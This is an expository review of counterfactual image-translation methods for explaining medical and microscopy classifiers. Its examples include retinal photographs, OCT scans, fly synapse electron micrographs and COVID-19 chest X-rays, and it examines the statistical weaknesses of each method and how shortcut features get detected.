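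The table suggests some of both. The first pass fell well short of 0.196, and the second came close to it. The third and fourth exceeded it, so f separated the translated classes more cleanly than the real ones. With 200 photographs, the intervals are wide enough to leave some doubt about the overshoot. An exaggerated picture can still help a viewer notice a faint difference, but it doesn't show how large that difference is in real eyes, and repeated translation would also amplify a quirk of the translator. When Matsui and colleagues translated brain maps repeatedly, the process amplified a texture with no apparent biological meaning. Measuring the brightness of the fovea after each pass and comparing it with the range in real eyes with edema could show where exaggeration begins.

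### Measuring the change in real photographs

The last step of the study avoids much of this difficulty because it uses only photographs that no translator has altered. Narayanaswamy and colleagues drew ten concentric circles around the fovea and computed the average red, green and blue inside each, which gives 30 numbers per photograph. The paper puts the circles 5 mm apart, which is presumably a mistake, since an eye is only about 24 mm across. They trained two simple classifiers on these numbers, a linear one and a small neural network with one hidden layer, with and without an extra input for whether deposits were present.

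| Information given to the classifier | AUC, linear | AUC, small network |
|---|---|---|
| Colour averages | 0.724 | 0.763 |
| Presence of deposits | 0.741 | 0.741 |
| Both | 0.814 | 0.822 |
| All pixels (the original network f) | 0.847 | 0.847 |

Deposits alone predict edema as well as the network trained on the experts' labels, which suggests that this network learned little besides deposits. Adding the colour averages closes about three quarters of the gap between deposits and f. So a few numbers that a person can define account for most of the signal that f extracts from the pixels. This is a stronger result than a set of convincing translations, because the colours predict edema in real eyes whether or not the CycleGAN was trustworthy.

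The measured features match the best network less closely. That network, which also learned to predict other information about the patient, reached 0.89, and the measured features close only a little over half of that gap. Narayanaswamy and colleagues report the scores on their tuning set, which researchers normally use to adjust their models, so the scores may be slightly high. The 200 photographs in the translation test also came from this set.

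Similar accuracy doesn't prove that f uses the same features. Swelling might alter both the brightness of the fovea and the appearance of small vessels nearby. A network that used only the vessels could then be as accurate as a classifier that used only the brightness. To test whether f relies on brightness, one could brighten only the area around the fovea in a photograph without edema and see whether f's score for edema rises. Comparing the two classifiers' mistakes photograph by photograph would also help. The study includes neither test.

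Besides the brightening, the 30 averages reflect the overall tint of the eye, which varies with pigmentation and camera exposure, and some of the yellow of the deposits. Drawing the same circles around another part of the retina would show how much of the AUC comes from such general differences.

In *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) used a stricter procedure to study how networks recognise a person's sex from a fundus photograph, which ophthalmologists cannot do. They used heatmaps and other explanation tools to compile a long list of possible differences between the sexes. At the usual significance threshold, about one in twenty tests finds a difference by chance when none exists, so they used 100 new photographs to shorten the list and 400 others to test the remaining differences. Men had a darker area around the optic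 disc and more branches in their blood vessels. The effects were small. The largest, in the number of points where vessels meet, was 0.30 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUC of only about 0.58 if the values are normally distributed. Testing on separate sets of photographs protects against chance findings, but it can't show that the network uses the features that were confirmed.

A CycleGAN also changes deposits and brightness together, which makes it hard to tell which one moved f's score. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) studied classifiers that predict sex, smoking and high blood pressure from fundus photographs. They used StylEx, a generator that is trained with help from f and has many separate internal settings. They changed one setting at a time, recorded how often f's score moved by more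 than 0.15, and showed the most influential changes to a panel of experts. Changing settings individually comes closer to testing what f relies on, although a single setting may still alter several visible features. Lang and colleagues treat the results as hypotheses and do not claim to have identified causes.

### Ageing eyes, with no classifier to explain

Menten, Holland and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Healthy Retinal Aging with Deep Learning*, adapted StarGAN to OCT scans of the retina. Their translator takes a scan with a target age and sex, and returns the same eye as it might look at that age or in a person of that sex. They want to see the differences between classes, not explain the decisions of a classifier f, so the objection that f might ignore those differences does not apply.

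Training used one scan from each of 46,444 people aged 40 to 75 in UK Biobank, a large British health study. Separate networks then checked the translated scans. One estimated age with an average error of 4.2 years, compared with 4.1 on real scans. Another recognised the intended sex in 79.7% of translated scans, compared with 79.5% accuracy on real ones. Five ophthalmologists correctly told real from generated scans 76.6% of the time on average, and two of them were almost always right because they looked at the background behind and in front of the retina.

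Menten and colleagues then measured the layers. The layer containing the ganglion cells, which send signals to the brain, thinned by 0.5 micrometres per decade, and the other layers changed by 0.2 or less. These averages mostly agree with earlier studies of the same UK Biobank participants. The agreement is better evidence that the translator learned the patterns in this dataset than that retinas in general age this way, since 70-year-olds and 40-year-olds also come from different generations. Menten and colleagues add that some of the apparent ageing in the translations may come from early disease in some eyes.

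Predictions for a single eye are much less certain. Each pixel is 7 micrometres high, so a shift of 0.5 micrometres is a fourteenth of a pixel. The software that traced the layers was off by 4.2 micrometres on average. Averaging over thousands of scans can reveal such a small shift, but one person's scan can't. Fewer than 5% of participants had a second scan, usually taken two to four years later.

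In the edema study, edema is associated with a brightening of the fovea, and the translator darkens the fovea when it removes the disease. Menten and colleagues also cite this study, but they describe darkening as the sign of disease.

### Stronger edits and lost identity

Newer generators let the user set the size of a change directly instead of repeating the translation. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals* (Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues, 2025) uses a classifier for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina's blood vessels, to guide a diffusion model. A penalty on distance from the original image controls the size of the change. Lowering the penalty produced more and larger lesions, and at the lowest penalty the blood vessels changed too. At the penalty chosen for the study, ten readers asked to pick the generated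 photograph out of three were right 36% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing.

The realism had a drawback for explanation. When an ordinary classifier guided the generation, the added lesions were hardly noticeable, so Ilanchezian and colleagues combined that classifier with a second, less accurate one that they had trained to resist adversarial perturbations. The images therefore reflect two classifiers and a generator, which adds to Kelly and colleagues' worry about explaining one black box with another.

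The generator in Schmidt, Berens and Müller's *Ordinal Diffusion Models for Color Fundus Images* (2026) takes a severity number from 0 (no retinopathy) to 4 (the most advanced stage), including values in between. A separate classifier's predictions matched the intended stages of generated photographs more closely (0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement) than they matched the labels of real photographs (0.63). Schmidt and colleagues suggest that the generator may overemphasise the main features of each stage, or that many of the real labels are wrong. Exaggeration would not be surprising, because their sampling formula multiplies the effect of the severity number on each denoising step by seven. An adjustable severity scale therefore doesn't remove the problem that repeated translation has.

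Large edits can also make a scan look like another person's eye. Posada, Karbole and colleagues (2026), in *When the Edit Changes the Patient*, tested three ways of editing OCT scans with text instructions to a diffusion model. All three produced realistic scans and changed the disease about equally well, but stronger edits preserved less of the eye's identity. For one method, at the setting that gave the best realism and disease changes, four clinically trained readers judged the original and edited scans to show different eyes more often than the same eye. A weaker setting preserved identity much better, and its scans were only slightly less realistic. If the eye has changed, a difference map mixes signs of disease with another person's layer thicknesses and vessels.

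Menten and colleagues had checked for this by using a network to match artificially aged right eyes to the real left eyes of the same people. The network picked the correct left eye from 1,000 candidates 65.8% of the time. But they had aged these eyes only to the date of the person's next scan, a few years at most, so the result is weak evidence about a jump of several decades. The edema study has no comparable check. Running a network that recognizes images of the same eye after each of the four passes would show whether the later images, where the brightening is easiest to see, still match the original patient.

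## Microscope images: synapses and protein aggregates

A network can identify from electron microscope images which neurotransmitter a fly synapse releases, but human experts cannot do so reliably. Nobody therefore knows beforehand what an explanation of this network should show. By contrast, people expect an X-ray translated towards pneumonia to show cloudy lungs, and may accept an explanation simply because it does. For synapses, a plausible picture is weak evidence, so explanations have to be tested with measurements.

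A synapse is a contact where one neuron signals another by releasing a chemical, called a neurotransmitter, that excites or inhibits the receiving neuron. In flies, acetylcholine mainly excites, GABA inhibits, and glutamate can do either. Researchers have used electron microscopy to map the connections of a whole fly brain, but the images do not directly show which neurotransmitter a neuron uses. Laboratory methods can take weeks per cell type, and they had covered only about 700 of the roughly 7,000 types in the central brain. In larger animals, experts can tell excitatory from inhibitory synapses by their symmetry or by the shape of the vesicles, the tiny bubbles that hold the neurotransmitter, but they have no reliable sign in flies.

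### A classifier for six transmitters

Eckstein, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster*, trained a classifier f to recognise whether a synapse releases acetylcholine, GABA, glutamate, dopamine, serotonin or octopamine. They collected published results on the transmitters of 356 cell types, located the same cells in the microscope images, and labelled every synapse of a neuron with that neuron's known transmitter. This assumes that each neuron releases only one of the six. The input to f is a cube of image data with 640-nanometre edges, centred on the sending side of a synapse.

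The main test used 40,104 synapses from 185 neurons held out from training, all from the brain of one female fly. Averaged over the transmitters, f classified 87% of synapses correctly. Assigning each neuron the transmitter that f predicted most often for its synapses gave the correct answer for 94% of neurons. On a second, partial brain, prepared and stained with a different laboratory process, accuracy was 78% for synapses and 91% for neurons.

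Voting improves accuracy surprisingly little. The vote included only neurons with more than 30 synapses in the test set, and if f independently had an 87% chance of classifying each synapse correctly, a majority vote over 30 synapses would almost never be wrong. The mistakes must therefore cluster in particular neurons, whose synapses share something that causes f to misclassify them.

The averages also don't show how little data some classes had. All the serotonin synapses in the first brain's labelled data came from five neurons, and all the octopamine synapses from six. The five serotonin neurons were divided among training, validation and test sets, so the test result for serotonin comes from at most three neurons. When Eckstein and colleagues later compared predictions for the whole brain with the literature, f was right for only 33% of the cell types known to use serotonin.

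### Brain region and ancestry

f could name the transmitter without using any trace of it. Neurons with the same transmitter often lie in the same part of the brain, and the tissue around a synapse may look different from one region to another. Ancestry is another possible clue. A hemilineage is a group of around 100 neurons that descend from the same stem cell and develop together. Earlier experiments on the fly's nerve cord, its counterpart to the spinal cord, had shown that each hemilineage there uses only one of acetylcholine, glutamate and GABA. A network that recognised the hemilineage from some unrelated trait could look up the transmitter, so to speak.

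To check for both shortcuts, Eckstein and colleagues also split the data by brain region and by hemilineage, so that the test synapses came from regions or hemilineages missing from the training set. Accuracy remained high, and they conclude that f is unlikely to use these shortcuts. The hemilineage check does not cover serotonin or octopamine, because neither appeared in that test set.

Each division of the data also requires training a new network. The results show that a synapse contains enough information to identify the transmitter without using region or ancestry. But the original f was trained on neurons from all over the brain, and it may still use region or ancestry when that information is available. The circular crops of retinal photographs had the same limitation.

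### Looking for differences in translated pairs

Ordinary heatmaps highlighted areas that were too large and varied too much from image to image to interpret. Eckstein and colleagues suspect that the heatmaps responded to what they call distractors, such as the orientation of the synapse, the thickness of the tissue section or variations in brightness. An image and its translation show the same synapse at the same angle in the same section, so these distractors should cancel out.

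They trained 15 independent CycleGANs, one for each pair of transmitters, on flat images from the classifier's training set. They also retrained f on flat images, and kept a real image and its translation only if the retrained f scored the real image at least 0.8 for its own class and the translation at least 0.8 for the target class. For each remaining image pair, they found the smallest mask whose contents, when swapped between the two images, changed the decision. They then examined the 40 image pairs with the smallest masks for each combination of transmitters and recorded what had changed inside the mask.

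This procedure explains only the flat version of the classifier. The network with 87% accuracy takes a cube as input and may use shapes that extend in depth, which the results cannot show. Sorting by mask size also favours compact features. If f responded to the overall grey level of the cell, the masks would be large, so those pairs would rarely be among the 40.

A person also has to describe the change in words. Eckstein and colleagues argued in the workshop paper on their method that numerical scoring prevents observer bias. Scoring can prevent bias in the choice of attribution method, but not in deciding whether the change inside a mask is "a brighter gap" or "a blurrier edge".

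To filter out accidental changes made by only one translator, the 2024 study accepted a difference only if it appeared in both directions of translation. For example, turning GABA images into acetylcholine images brightened the gap between the neurons, and turning acetylcholine images into GABA images darkened it. This check is weaker than it seems because the cycle loss trains each translator to undo the other's changes. If one translator introduces a spurious change, the loss pushes the other to introduce the opposite change.

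The differences involve several parts of the synapse:

- The synaptic cleft is the narrow gap between the two neurons, which the transmitter crosses.
- The T-bar is a dark, T-shaped structure on the sending side, close to where vesicles release their contents.
- The postsynaptic density is a dark layer on the receiving side of the cleft.
- Dense core vesicles have a dark centre. They often hold substances such as dopamine or larger signalling molecules, while acetylcholine, glutamate and GABA come in small, clear vesicles.

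Eckstein and colleagues found at least one difference for every pair of transmitters, though some are tiny. Between GABA and glutamate, for example, the diameter of the vesicles changes by less than one pixel, or 4 nanometres. This is still visible because it alters the grey values along the vesicle's edge, but a viewer would hardly notice it without seeing the same vesicle in both versions.

### Measuring 222 real synapses

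To check whether these differences also appear in real images, annotators traced the clefts, vesicles and T-bars in 222 of them (85 with acetylcholine, 75 with GABA and 62 with glutamate). The annotators did not know which class f had predicted. The structure counts below cover only the classes being compared.

| Feature | Difference in real images | Structures measured | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
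| Brightness of the cleft | Acetylcholine brighter than GABA and glutamate | 219 clefts | ≤ 0.0001 |
| Size of the vesicles | Glutamate larger than GABA | 2,535 vesicles | ≤ 0.001 |
| Darkness of the T-bar | Glutamate darker than acetylcholine | 147 T-bars | ≤ 0.001 |

A p-value of 0.001 means that a difference at least this large would arise by chance about once in a thousand samples if the classes were the same. The translations had predicted each difference and its direction, which makes chance an even less likely explanation. This strongly supports the CycleGANs, given that experts had been unable to find reliable signs on their own.

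The p-value for vesicles is probably too low. Eckstein and colleagues acknowledge that the test treats every vesicle as an independent observation, but each synapse contributed about 18 of them. If sizes within a synapse had a correlation of 0.1, those 18 vesicles would carry about as much information as seven independent ones. Synapses of the same neuron may also resemble each other, which would affect all three measurements. All the images came from one fly, so the p-values don't measure how much flies differ.

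The measurements cover three of the 15 neurotransmitter pairs, those among acetylcholine, GABA and glutamate. The other 12 pairs each include dopamine, serotonin or octopamine, and the evidence for them is still what people saw in translated images.

A significant difference can also be too small to help much in telling synapses apart. Eckstein and colleagues trained a simple classifier (a logistic regression) to recognise the three transmitters from three of the measured features. Its balanced accuracy, the average over the classes, was 0.52, where guessing gives 0.33. The test set held only about 44 images, so the true value could easily be 0.1 higher or lower. Even the higher value would be far below the accuracy of f, which has the harder task of choosing among six transmitters. Eckstein and colleagues conclude that their list of features is incomplete. In the retinal study, by comparison,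 colour averages and deposits together came close to the accuracy of the original network.

### Evidence that f uses these features

The blind measurements involve neither the CycleGANs nor f, so they prove only that the classes differ. Evidence about f has to come from the masks. When swapping a small region changes the decision, f must respond to something in that region.

It is less certain what the classifier responds to, because the T-bar, the vesicles and the cleft lie close together. The masks follow the procedure from 2021, in which a smoothing step closes gaps with a window of 10 pixels. At 4 nanometres per pixel, the window spans 40 nanometres, roughly the diameter of a vesicle. A mask that seems to mark the cleft may therefore include part of the T-bar or a nearby vesicle, and the translator may have changed all of them.

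The annotators' outlines would make a direct test fairly easy. One could take a real GABA image, brighten only the pixels inside the outlined cleft to the level typical of acetylcholine, and run f again. If the acetylcholine score rose, that would show that f relies on cleft brightness. One could also use the outlines to darken a T-bar or enlarge the vesicles slightly.

There is some indirect evidence that vesicle size is one of the main clues. If so, coarser images should make glutamate and GABA, the transmitters that f confuses most often, harder to tell apart. The network did confuse glutamate with GABA more often on the second brain, where each pixel is 8 nanometres wide and a size difference of less than 4 nanometres is less than half a pixel. But the second brain was also stained differently, and its synapses were detected automatically, which produces more mistakes than the human annotation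 used for the first.

### When f names the wrong transmitter

The largest error concerns Kenyon cells, which are neurons in the mushroom body, a part of the fly brain involved in memory. Kenyon cells release acetylcholine, but f assigned dopamine to 99.9% of them in both brains. Eckstein and colleagues had left these cells out of the training data because the cells have unusual-looking synapses and probably release other substances as well.

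Neighbouring dopamine synapses do not seem to explain the error. They could have affected f's predictions because the image cube includes the area around the central synapse. Many dopamine neurons connect to the axons of Kenyon cells, the branches that carry their output, while few connect to the dendrites, which mainly receive input. If neighbouring synapses had caused the error, it should be rarer at the dendrites, but f assigned 95% of dendrites to dopamine, compared with 77% of axons.

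Eckstein and colleagues suggest two other causes. Kenyon cell synapses may be unusual, or the training images of dopamine synapses may have had Kenyon cell synapses in the background, so that f learned the shortcut of associating their appearance with dopamine. Translated pairs could help distinguish these causes. If f uses the background, masks for dopamine images from the mushroom body should often fall on neighbouring synapses rather than the central one.

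False synapse detections can reveal something about f without any image translation. A reviewer checked 4,306 places where software had detected a synapse and found that 32% were false detections. Among the places that f had labelled octopamine, 43% were false. Eckstein and colleagues infer that f may tend to label images octopamine when they contain dark structures unrelated to a synapse.

f also has to choose one of its six classes when none is right. It assigned acetylcholine to most neurons known to use glycine, for example, and octopamine to the eight kinds of photoreceptor in the eye, which may use histamine. A counterfactual image that turns such a synapse from "acetylcholine" into "GABA" would correctly show what separates two of f's answers, but neither answer describes the synapse.

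### QuAC

In December 2024, Adjavon and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the fly study, released the preprint *Quantitative Attributions with Counterfactuals*, or QuAC. QuAC keeps the sequence of translation, attribution and masks but replaces the CycleGANs with one StarGAN for all classes.

According to *Training from a YAML file*, Funke Lab's tutorial for the software, the translator uses style codes and reference images, as StarGAN v2 does. The style, cycle and identity losses all have weight 1, and the loss that rewards varied outputs is turned off to make training more stable. None of these losses uses f, so the translator is independent in the sense used here. During training, f is used only to measure how well translation is going.

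It does so with two numbers, the translation rate and the conversion rate. The translation rate is another name for the flip rate. The conversion rate is the share of images for which at least one of several attempts succeeds, ten by default. Attempts on the same image can differ because the translator has a random component. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, the translation rate would be 30%, while the conversion rate would be 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Real attempts on the same image will be more alike, especially without a reward for variety, so the gap should be smaller.

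Choosing among ten attempts also lets f influence the result. One of the ten images may cross the decision boundary only because of a faint pattern to which f happens to be sensitive, and if a user keeps the image that f accepts, this one becomes the explanation. The risk is smaller than with a classifier loss, because training cannot tune the pattern to f, but it grows with the number of attempts. Running a second classifier on the selected images would help catch such cases.

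QuAC also changes the final explanation from a full translation to the real image with a few altered patches, which is easier to read. Funke Lab points out in the software's guide to attribution that the translator may alter regions that did not need to change, so QuAC uses attribution to find the regions that matter to f and keeps only the changes there. The patched image also tests f more directly than the 2021 hybrids, which put parts of the real image back into the translation. If f assigns the patched image to the target class, those patches are enough to change its decision about a real image. The guide calls them the "necessary regions of change", which is too strong, since other patches might have worked as well.

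### Synthetic cells with known differences

Nobody has a complete list of the differences between classes of real synapses, so it is impossible to say how many a method misses. Adjavon and colleagues therefore built *Fictus aggregatum*, a synthetic dataset of cell images whose classes represent different levels of protein aggregation, the clumping of proteins inside a cell. Because a program draws the images, the researchers know every difference between the classes.

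They wanted to know whether QuAC would find all of these differences. Funke Lab's *Example gallery* reports that the changes were generally as expected, although the method sometimes made them "in surprising ways". This is encouraging, but QuAC could still have missed a feature. In Arudkar and colleagues' artificial brain disease, the average map showed only one of two signs, because one was enough to change the decision. QuAC's translator has no classifier loss, so it should be less likely to stop after one change. Its masks can still leave out changes, because they keep only those needed to change f's decision.

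A translator can make a surprising change that is still valid. A cell with more aggregation might have more, larger or brighter clumps, and a translator could reach the target class through any of these changes if all of them occur in the data. A user with real images could not tell a valid change from a mistake. With synthetic cells, the user can measure the number, size and brightness of the clumps before and after translation and compare them with the settings of the program that drew the cells.

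Funke Lab reports that QuAC revealed previously unknown visual differences in fly synapses. Adjavon and colleagues also apply QuAC to f's mistakes, where it can reveal unexpected similarities between classes and differences within one class. For example, when f labels an acetylcholine synapse as dopamine, translating the image towards acetylcholine shows what would have to change for f to get it right. If the same change corrects f's label for many synapses of one cell type, that type probably shares a feature with dopamine synapses. If each synapse needs a different change, the errors are more likely to come from noise or poor images.

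### Requirements for the classifier and the data

According to Funke Lab's *The classifier*, a QuAC explanation can be no better than the classifier it explains. The guide recommends using a classifier that performs nearly as well as a human, and describes the method as ideal when the classifier outperforms one. This is sensible advice for someone who wants to learn about synapses, but it would be the wrong standard for an audit, because an auditor also needs to see why a bad classifier makes its decisions.

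The guide also warns that the translator and f, which run in sequence, must each receive pixel values in the range they were trained on. If f expects values from −1 to 1 but receives values from 0 to 1, every image will be too bright and too low in contrast for it, and its scores will be meaningless. Flip rates and attributions would be wrong too, although the pictures might look normal.

Funke Lab treats data collection as part of the method, because how people gather images determines whether the explanations can lead to a biological hypothesis. In the fly study, all the training images for the translators came from one brain, so differences in staining between animals could not separate the transmitters, but the features may be peculiar to that brain. Including a second animal would help only if each transmitter appeared in both, since a translator could otherwise learn the difference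 between the two preparations. The rare classes need more neurons as well as more synapses. From thousands of images of five serotonin neurons, a translator may learn what those five cells look like, and it could not separate their individual traits from the effects of serotonin.

### Tumour tissue

Pathologists examine thin, stained slices of tissue under a light microscope, and classifiers can now predict some genetic traits of a tumour from images of these slices. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* uses a diffusion model called MoPaDi to explain such classifiers. One test concerns microsatellite instability, a trait of some bowel cancers caused by faulty DNA repair. MoPaDi changes a small image of tissue gradually, and a number α sets the strength of the change. Most images reached the target class at low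 values of α.

Three other classifiers, each built on a different large network for tissue images, then scored the changed images. As α increased, all three classifiers' predicted probabilities of the trait moved in the intended direction. This makes it unlikely that the changes are adversarial perturbations that work on only one network. A steady shift is also more convincing than a single flipped prediction, because it shows that the other classifiers respond to the size of the change.

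The three classifiers were less independent than their designs suggest, because all of them were trained on images from the same collection of bowel cancers, including the original images on which the test was based. They could therefore all rely on the same shortcut, such as a darker stain at hospitals that supplied more of the tumours with the trait.

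## When the translation shows the dataset and not the classifier

If the hospitals that supply more tumours of one kind also stain their slides darker, a translator trained on those slides will darken the tissue when translating images to that kind, whether or not any classifier uses the stain. The measurements in the retinal and synapse studies confirmed that the classes differ, but not that the classifier f relies on those differences.

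### One translation for every classifier

A translator trained independently of f turns a given X-ray x into the same image G(x) whatever f is, even if f is a network with random weights. Information about f enters only afterwards, when we check whether its prediction flips and when we use attribution or hybrid images. The flip check gives a single yes or no for all the changes together, so almost everything specific to f has to come from the attribution step.

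For some purposes, this independence from the classifier is a strength. Baumgartner, Koch and colleagues (2017), in *Visual Feature Attribution using Wasserstein GANs*, wanted to map all the effects of Alzheimer's disease on the brain. Like Zia and colleagues, they left out the classifier because it can ignore some signs of the disease. Their translator makes scans of people with Alzheimer's look like scans of people with mild cognitive impairment, a lesser decline that raises the risk of Alzheimer's. Some people in the dataset were scanned at both stages, and the predicted changes were very close to the real ones.

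A classifier loss makes the translator depend on f, but the translator can still change features that f doesn't use. Suppose f doesn't use the letter that the hospital stamps on its films. Changing the letter then has no effect on the classifier loss, so that loss doesn't penalise the change. The adversarial loss still favours it, because the discriminator could otherwise use the letter to recognise translations. Only the terms that preserve the original image penalise the change, and they apply equally to features that f uses.

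Sorting the training images by f's decisions instead of their labels helps, but only partly. Suppose half the patients are sick. A lesion appears in 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy, and a scanner tag appears in 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy. Within each group, the tag is equally common with and without a lesion. The classifier f uses only the lesion.

| How the images are sorted | Lesion in the two sets | Tag in the two sets |
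|---|---|---|
| By label | 90% and 10% | 80% and 20% |
| By f's decision | 100% and 0% | 74% and 26% |

Sorting the images by f's decision makes the lesion a perfect marker of the class, but the tag is still almost three times as common in one set as in the other. A translator that matches the two sets still has to remove most of the tags, even though f never uses them. The tag would be equally common in both sets only if it were unrelated to the lesion in the data as a whole.

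### A lesion and a tag

Let a be 1 if an image contains the lesion and 0 otherwise, and define b the same way for the tag. The lesion and the tag are both more common in the original class, and the translator removes both. The table compares four classifiers by the score they give the original class. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), turns any number t into a score between 0 and 1. It gives 0.95 for t = 3 and 0.05 for t = −3.

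| Image | Lesion only: sigmoid(6a − 3) | Tag only: sigmoid(6b − 3) | Either: sigmoid(6 max(a,b) − 3) | Both: sigmoid(6 min(a,b) − 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (a = 1, b = 1) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Translation (a = 0, b = 0) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Translation with lesion restored | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Translation with tag restored | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

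All four classifiers give the same score to the original, and likewise to the translation. The translation removes both the lesion and the tag, so the fall in f's score from 0.95 to 0.05 fits a pure tag detector as well as it fits a lesion detector. Someone who believes that f detects lesions will still take the fall as confirmation. Restoring the tag does not change the lesion-only classifier's score, however bright the tag is in the difference map.

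The "either" classifier is harder to explain correctly. Restoring either feature is enough, so a search for the smallest mask picks the one that covers fewer pixels and omits the other. If the tag is smaller, f appears to detect only the tag, though it would also recognise the lesion in an untagged image. If the lesion is smaller, the explanation looks medically sound and the shortcut goes unnoticed.

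With the "both" classifier, adding either feature alone to the translation does not restore the score, which suggests that f uses neither. But removing either feature from the original drops the score to 0.05. With the "either" classifier, removing one feature from the original has no effect, while adding one to the translation restores the score. A test for reliance should therefore be run on both the original and the translation.

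Real classifiers can also add up evidence. The score sigmoid(3a + 3b − 3) gives 0.95 and 0.05 for the same two images, and 0.50 when only one feature is present. Testing every combination of two features takes only the four images in the table, but ten features have 1,024 combinations, so in practice someone has to choose which ones to test.

One can also force the search away from the obvious feature. Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*, call an explanation trivial if it only changes what the classifier is supposed to detect, such as the smile for a smile classifier. Their method, DiVE, describes each image by a short code, estimates which parts of the code affect f most, holds those fixed, and looks for other ways to flip the decision. In one example about baldness, some images that flipped the decision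 still showed a bald man, so f had responded to something else. With a healthy, untagged image and the "either" classifier, a search that could not add the lesion would have to add the tag.

### COVID-19 X-rays from different collections

In 2021 Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee at the University of Washington audited classifiers that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. According to the Allen School (2021), the university's computer science school, the team trained networks on data assembled using the same approach as published papers. Such data were prone to what Janizek calls worst-case confounding, in which every positive image comes from one collection and every negative image from another. A translator trained on two such sets learns to turn one collection into the other. It cannot separate the disease from the collection's own markings, because the two always appear together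 in the data.

The classifiers did well on held-out images from the original collections, but their accuracy fell by half on images from other hospitals. This was strong evidence that they relied on shortcuts, though it did not show which ones. Some heatmaps highlighted the lungs, but others suggested possible shortcuts by highlighting text, arrows, the corners of the image, the diaphragm or the small letters that mark left and right.

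The team then used generative networks to make COVID-negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the altered images typically fooled the classifiers. DeGrave inferred that the classifiers used the features that the generative networks changed. As the lesion and tag show, this inference is too strong. The results prove that the classifiers used at least one of the changed features, but a classifier that used only the text would have been fooled equally well by images in which the lungs had also changed.

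The team got better evidence by editing X-rays manually. They took pairs of X-rays, one positive and one negative, and swapped the written text between them. The classifiers' performance again depended on the text. This edit changes one feature of a real image without using a generator, so it directly tests whether the classifiers rely on that feature. The team found that the classifiers also used the patient's position, but this would be hard to test the same way because posture can't be cut from one X-ray and pasted into another.

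The audit covered hundreds of networks, and their architecture made little difference to the results. Class differences are therefore more useful as clues than they may have seemed so far. When a dataset contains an easy shortcut, many different classifiers will probably learn it, so an independent translator can produce a good list of possible shortcuts before anyone has examined f.

### An ordinary classifier and a debiased one

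In 2023 Kumar and colleagues compared an ordinary classifier with a debiased one, using each to supervise its own CycleGAN through a classifier loss. In one dataset they planted a shortcut by drawing a black dot with a radius of 9 pixels in the centre of chest X-rays, mostly those with pneumonia. The dot appeared in 10% of healthy images. They report that it appeared in 90% of sick images, but their counts imply 78%. A second dataset used real medical devices, such as pacemakers, which appeared in 91% of the images with pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and 9% of the healthy ones.

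The ordinary classifier minimises the average error over all images, and using the dot lowers that error. The debiased classifier weights the error separately in each of four groups (sick or healthy, with or without the dot), so relying on the dot works poorly, because it gives the wrong label in two of the groups.

To score the translations, they trained a separate network d to detect the dot or the device, and measured how far its output changed:

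$$\text{SCLS}=|d(x)-d(x')|$$

Here x is the real image and x′ is its translation. The Spurious Correlation Latching Score (SCLS) is near 1 if the translator removes or adds the shortcut and near 0 if it leaves the shortcut alone.

| Measure | Dot: ordinary f | Dot: debiased f | Devices: ordinary f | Devices: debiased f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLS | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Average change in f's score | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
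| Similarity to the original, out of 100 | 98.0 | 98.4 | 98.2 | 98.4 |

The usual measures barely differ between the classifiers. All four translators change f's score by about as much as possible while keeping the image nearly intact, so these measures alone would not have been enough to tell that two of the classifiers were using shortcuts.

The gap in SCLS is evidence that a classifier loss can influence the translation more than the argument about discriminators implies. Both CycleGANs were trained on the same images, and both discriminators could have used a leftover dot to detect a translated pneumonia image. Yet the translator supervised by the debiased classifier mostly left the dot in place. Perhaps the loss terms that preserve the original image outweighed the adversarial loss. If so, the result depends on the loss weights, and a stronger adversarial loss could make the dot appear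 in the difference map even for a classifier that ignores it.

The published comparison fits two explanations, which a third CycleGAN, trained without any classifier, could have helped separate. A score near 0.8 would mean that the ordinary classifier's translations show little beyond the class difference, and that the debiased classifier kept its translator from removing the dot. A score near 0.1 would mean that the ordinary classifier caused the dot's removal.

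SCLS also measures how the picture changes, not how f responds to the dot. The best independent evidence that f relies on the dot is that the debiased classifier did better in the small groups, where the dot points to the wrong answer. Painting the dot on a healthy X-ray and running f again would have tested this directly. For the devices, d is imperfect, with an AUC of 0.82. If d learned from images in which devices usually accompany fluid, removing the fluid could change its output even when every device stays, which may account for part of the 0.22.

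### More planted shortcuts

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, checked whether classifiers relied on a shortcut before examining any explanations. They used X-rays labelled for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and added one of three shortcuts: a hospital tag in the corner, bright vertical lines, or a slanting obstruction across the lower part of the image. The shortcut appeared in 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive images and in none of the negative ones. The test images had the same proportions, so accuracy rose as the shortcut became more common and was almost perfect at 100%, which would have made the most misleading classifier look best to anyone judging by accuracy alone.

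They scored explanations only on images where adding or removing the shortcut flipped the prediction, because the classifier certainly relies on the shortcut in those images. The score is the share of the shortcut's pixels that fall among the 10% most strongly highlighted pixels. Of the six methods they tested, Attri-Net, which contains a GAN-based translator, had the best balance across the three shortcuts.

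The test still doesn't show whether a map marks the tag because the classifier relies on it or because the classes differ in it. At 0% contamination, no image has the tag. As contamination rises, the tag becomes both a larger difference between the classes and a shortcut the classifier is more likely to use. A map that marked every difference between the classes would also score well, because marks outside the tag don't lower the score. Separating the two explanations requires a classifier that ignores a tag present in the data, and the debiased classifier of Kumar and colleagues comes close to this.

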